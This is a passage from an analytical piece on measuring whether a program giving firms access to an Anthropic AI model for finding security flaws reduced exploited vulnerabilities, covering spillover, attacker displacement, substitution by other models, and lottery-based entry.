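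The June entrants are a better match for the April ones, because Anthropic judged both groups suitable. But the June group joined only eight weeks after the April group. In the earlier worked example, a repair took 58 to 88 days from discovery to installation, so few of the April group's patches would have reached users before the June group joined.

Shared code makes the program look less useful than it is, because when a partner repairs an open-source library, outside firms that use the library benefit too. Suppose such repairs prevented five exploited flaws per 100 products in the outside group. Without them, that group's rate would have risen from 20 to 35 per 100 products, and the true reduction for the April entrants would be 37% rather than 27%. Researchers could limit this error by counting flaws in shared components separately from flaws in a company's own code.

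Attackers who change targets have the opposite effect. If attackers turned to five of the outside group's 30 exploited flaws because the partners' products had become too difficult to attack, the normal increase was only from 20 to 25. The reduction for the April entrants is then 12%, and the program has left the outside firms worse off. A count of attacks across the whole economy would help to detect this.

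The outside firms could also use other AI models, such as GPT-5.5. The test would therefore measure the benefit of joining Glasswing rather than the benefit of AI to defenders in general, and a result of zero could mean that those models were just as good.

An outsider can't run this test today because Anthropic hasn't published the names of most members. It could give the list to independent researchers in confidence, along with the date each member started using the model. A simpler option for future programs is to choose by lottery who joins first and who waits three months, whenever a developer has more qualified applicants than places. Selection would then no longer distort the comparison, and the developer would turn away no more defenders than it does already.
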